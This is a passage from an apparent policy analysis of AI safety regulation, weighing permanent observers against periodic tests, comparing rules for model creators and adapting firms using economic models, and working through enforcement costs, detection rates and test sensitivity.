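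A developer that refuses observers should face more tests than one that accepts them. Charnock and colleagues warn that while access is voluntary, well-intentioned companies take on legal and reputational risks that others avoid, which could discourage all companies from granting access. Extra tests for those that refuse would reduce this disadvantage. But the regulator shouldn't let developers choose freely between extra tests and observers, because a developer that knows its own weaknesses will pick whichever method is less likely to find them.

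### Testing developers or the firms that build on their models

Most AI products, such as a travel agency's booking assistant or a hospital's note-taking tool, come from companies that adapt somebody else's model. A regulator could test those products or the models they use.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a modest safety rule can make products less safe if it applies only to the firms that adapt a general-purpose AI. In their model, a creator builds the AI, a specialist adapts it, and the two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. Each pays for the safety it adds, and the cost grows with the square of the amount. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for the creator, the specialist or both.

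In the simplest example from Laufer and colleagues, safety without any rule is 0.5. Setting a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist lowers safety to 0.49, even though the specialist already exceeded that minimum. The creator knows the specialist must now reach 0.49 regardless, so it contributes less and leaves the specialist to make up the difference. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the two share revenue, some minimum just below the unregulated level has this effect. Minimums for both companies can instead raise safety, because each can count on the other to do its part. With minimums of 0.5 for the creator and 1 for the finished product, safety doubles and both companies earn more.

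They assume that the companies always obey the rule or leave the market. The table shows the same example without that assumption, with the revenue split equally.

| Rule and what the companies expect | Safety the creator adds | Safety the specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist, fully enforced | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| The same minimum, and both expect no enforcement | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
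| The same minimum, and only the creator expects enforcement | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Minimums for both companies, fully enforced | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If everybody expects the regulator to do nothing, the rule has no effect. The rule does harm when the creator expects enforcement and the specialist does not. The creator then stops contributing because it expects the specialist to comply, the specialist does as little as it likes, and safety falls by half. This could happen because a specialist that deals with the regulator directly and has noticed that tests are rare might well know more about enforcement than a model developer on another continent.

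Either company can also gain by going below its minimum if it expects no penalty. The specialist would add 0.25 instead of 0.5 and gain 0.0625, in units where the finished product earns 1. The creator, if it trusts the specialist to comply, would cut its contribution to about 0.29 and gain 0.164. The creator's gain is more than two and a half times as large, so on these numbers it needs an expected fine larger by the same factor, and the regulator should direct most of its detection effort at the creator.

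By contrast, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that a minimum standard for either the provider or its customers never reduces total safety. In Tsoy's analysis, several competing firms pay one provider for its AI model. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and competition generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The provider may invest too little, because its safety work benefits every customer and the fees it negotiates return only part of that benefit. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their model, which uses a simpler cost function and leaves out competition and detailed bargaining.

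A rule for the provider can still achieve little in Tsoy's model. If it requires less than the firms would have reached anyway, they cut their own work by as much as the provider adds, and the total stays the same. A rule strict enough to raise the total also lowers profits, and may drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with "sufficiently large fines", and leaves out catastrophic risks. Without that enforcement, the firms would do only as much as the market rewards. The market might reward a fair amount of work to prevent toxic answers and bad advice, but it may reward very little work to prevent help with attacks on third parties, because the victims aren't the firm's customers.

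The two models disagree about rules for adapting firms, but both suggest that the creator does too little on its own. The number of companies also favors testing developers. Testing 20 developers in 42% of years costs about $42 million a year. Testing 2,000 adapting firms at the same frequency would cost about $83 million even at $100,000 a test, and a flaw in a widely used model would appear in many products.

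American legislators have mostly started with developers. Illinois's new audit duty covers only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In the EU, a failed test leads to a fine more easily for a product that breaks a ban than for a general-purpose model. If this makes enforcement stricter for products, the result would resemble the arrangement that Laufer and colleagues warn about.

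Firms that adapt a model still need some tests, since they can add tools or remove filters. When a product fails, the regulator can ask the original model the same questions, with its standard safeguards in place. If the original model also fails, its creator should be held responsible. Otherwise, the firm that adapted it should be.

### What the calculation leaves out

The saving c depends on what competitors do, although the analysis treats it as fixed. Suppose skipping the work is worth $200 million to a developer whose rivals are careful, and $600 million if they are all cutting corners, because a developer that fell behind them would lose customers. With p at one in six and the fine at the ceiling, the expected fine is $200 million. That is enough to keep a careful industry careful, but not to change one that is already cutting corners. To change it, the regulator needs a p of at least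 0.5, which takes two tests a year at a sensitivity of 0.4. Once everyone is doing the work, the regulator can test less, if it can credibly threaten to resume frequent testing.

Bova and colleagues model such a race and find that a detection rate of around 0.6 best aligns the companies' choices with society's interest. If the rate is badly chosen, regulators slow companies that society would rather let proceed. The 0.6 figure depends on the penalties in their model, so it is not a target for real regulators, but it is well above one in six.

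Detection can also prevent harm when fines fail to deter. Some developers will skip the work despite the fine, perhaps because they think their system is safe. Suppose the flaw then has a 5% chance each year of causing an irreversible disaster, and each year's tests come too late to stop that year's disaster. With a p of one in six, there is about a 24% chance that the disaster happens before anyone catches the flaw. With observers who notice nine times in ten, the chance is 5.5%. The cost comparison leaves this out, so for irreversible harms it understates the case for observers, and particularly for checks before release.

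The regulator may not know s. Suppose it thinks its test has a sensitivity of 0.4 but might have one of 0.02. Testing in 42% of years costs $2.1 million and deters the developer if s is 0.4. If s is 0.02, the expected fine is $10 million, the developer skips the work, and the public bears $500 million of expected harm. Permanent observers cost about $13 million more and deter in both cases, so they are worth the extra money if the chance that s is 0.02 is more than about one in 40. Deterrence depends on what the developer believes, so a weak test may work for a while if the developer thinks it is sensitive. But the developer can try similar tests on its own system and may discover the weakness before the regulator does.

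A larger trial of the test's sensitivity can save more money than it costs. A regulator that plans for the low end of the ten-flaw trial's range, a sensitivity of 0.12, needs to test each developer twice a year. If it plants a hundred flaws instead and the low end rises to 0.30, it needs only one test per developer in 56% of years. Across 20 developers, that saves about $144 million a year, enough to fund a large trial every time the models change.
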